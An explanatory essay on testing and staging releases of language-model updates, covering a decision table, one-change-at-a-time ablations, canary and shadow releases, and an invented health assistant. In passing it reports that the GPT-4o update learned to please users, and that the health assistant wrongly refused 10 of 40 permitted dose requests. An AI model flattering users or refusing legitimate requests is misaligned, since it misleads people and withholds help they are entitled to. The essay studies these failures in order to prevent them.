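| Yes | No loss | Found | Uneasy, with no clear reason | Investigate before releasing |
| Yes | No loss | Missed | Too few ratings to tell | Collect human ratings |
| Yes | No loss | Missed | No loss in a large expert sample | Release in stages |
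| Yes | Loss | Found or missed | Too few ratings to tell | Collect human ratings |
| Yes | Loss | Found or missed | No loss | Investigate the answers where they disagree |
| Yes | Interval too wide | Found or missed | No loss | Investigate with more prompts |
| No | No loss | Found or missed | No loss | Investigate why the update didn't work |
| Yes or no | Any result | Found or missed | Experts confirm a serious loss | Revert, or keep the old version |

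The people in the fourth column must be suited to the question. Users' approval of GPT-4o doesn't cancel the experts' unease, so that update belongs in the second row at best. OpenAI describes no matched-register comparison or planted losses, which would put it closer to the third. Before its release, the Claude Code change also belonged in the third row, because Anthropic mentions no test of whether its evaluations could detect the kind of loss that brevity might cause. Once the broader tests and the complaints agreed, reverting the change had little downside.

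In the sixth row, reading the answers can show that a real difference is minor. When OpenAI's LLM graders compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, they found statistically significant declines in two categories of disallowed content, sexual exploitation and threatening hate speech. Researchers read the sexual exploitation outputs and concluded that they broke the policy but were of low severity. For threatening hate speech, OpenAI observed that an existing model, o4-mini, performed similarly. That is a weaker defence, since another model's poor score doesn't make the decline from GPT-4o any smaller. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements in both categories.

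A table like this still needs thresholds. Chishti and colleagues propose setting them separately for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass at least 95% of its backend tests, format every output correctly and have no security violations. They acknowledge setting the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. Some prompts also passed in one run and failed in the next, so a single pass or fail can be due to chance.

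Requiring zero violations is also less strict than it sounds. If a team sees none in $n$ independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper end of a 95% interval. After ten clean answers, the rate could still be over 25%, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

### Testing one change at a time

OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately, and the main ones looked beneficial, but it suspects that they caused the trouble in combination. Anthropic also reports that the length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Adding one change at a time to the old version can miss such effects. Anthropic later removed one change at a time from the finished version, which can reveal them.

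In the invented example, the health assistant's new version wrongly refused 10 of the 40 dose requests it should have answered. Suppose the team builds two more versions, each with only one of the changes:

| Version | Wrong refusals out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Old | 0 |
| Plain prose only | 0 |
| Dose rule only | 3 |
| Both changes | 10 |

Separately, the changes account for three wrong refusals. The other seven come from the combination:

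$$10 - 3 - 0 + 0 = 7$$

One possible reason is that 120 words leave too little room for a dose and its conditions, so the assistant gives a referral instead. Removing the plain-prose instruction from the finished version would prevent seven wrong refusals, and removing the dose rule would prevent all ten, including those seven. With only 40 requests, the difference between three and ten could partly be chance, so the team should repeat the test with more requests.

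Testing every combination of prompt lines soon becomes impractical, since ten lines have 1,024 combinations. Testing the full prompt and ten versions with one line missing takes only 11 tests. But if two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the team could wrongly rule them both out.

### Releasing in stages

Some losses will get through any set of tests, and a gradual release limits how many people they reach. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with offline tests on fixed prompts, where a serious violation stops the update. The new version then answers copies of live requests (shadow traffic), and only the team sees the results. After that, a small share of users gets the new version (a canary release).

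For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a canary release, which sends 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old version if error rates rise or satisfaction falls. That would limit many ordinary failures, but it might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. Users in the A/B test had liked that update, and satisfaction is a poor warning sign when a model has learned to please. OpenAI also took about two days after the full rollout to establish that there was a problem, and a 5% canary would have produced far fewer complaints.

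The old version should keep running alongside the canary so both receive the same mix of questions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data can shift during the comparison, and that researchers have done little formal study of canary releases of models when this happens. It treats the comparison's length and the rollback margin as things to test. A figure such as 48 hours is therefore a convention, and a product with few users may need much longer.

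An automated release gate can enforce its checks but can't show that they are sufficient. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that one gate approved 36 of 38 test runs over four weeks and blocked a version with inadequate citations. No approved version triggered a rollback in later runs, but those runs used the gate's own criteria, so they would have missed any loss the criteria didn't cover.

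Every failure that gets through should become a permanent test. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* builds its fixed regression suite partly from earlier failures and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the main documents change. The results also record why the company accepted or withdrew an update, which a health company may have to show a regulator.

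### What the health team should do

The two changes to the invented health assistant need separate decisions. The dose rule isn't ready, because the new version both broke the rule and refused questions it should have answered. The team should take the rule out of this release and repair it.

Plain prose is in the third row of the table. The matched-register comparison showed no loss, but the judge barely reacted to deleted warnings, and no expert has yet checked whether the new answers leave any out.

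The existing answers also come from a version with both changes. The team should therefore build a version with only the plain-prose change, run the 220 prompts again and repeat the matched-register comparison. A pharmacist can then check each new answer against its list of required facts. The check takes a little over seven hours at two minutes an answer, so the team doesn't need to wait for a better judge.

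If the pharmacist finds a missing warning that the old answer included, the team should hold the release and look for the cause. The assistant may tend to drop the last of several warning signs to stay within 120 words, in which case the limit needs an exception. If the pharmacist finds no such omission, the true rate of omissions for questions like these could still be as high as about 1.4%, which is low enough to start with shadow traffic but not to skip the later stages.

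Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day. A 5% canary lasting two days covers 1,000 questions. If 1% of the answers lack a needed warning, about ten people get an incomplete answer, compared with 100 a day after a full release. Those ten are unlikely to complain, because they don't know what the answer left out. So during the canary the pharmacist should read a random sample of about 300 answers, which at that rate has a 95% chance of including at least one that lacks a needed warning. If the pharmacist finds one, the team should send all users back to the old version while it finds out why.
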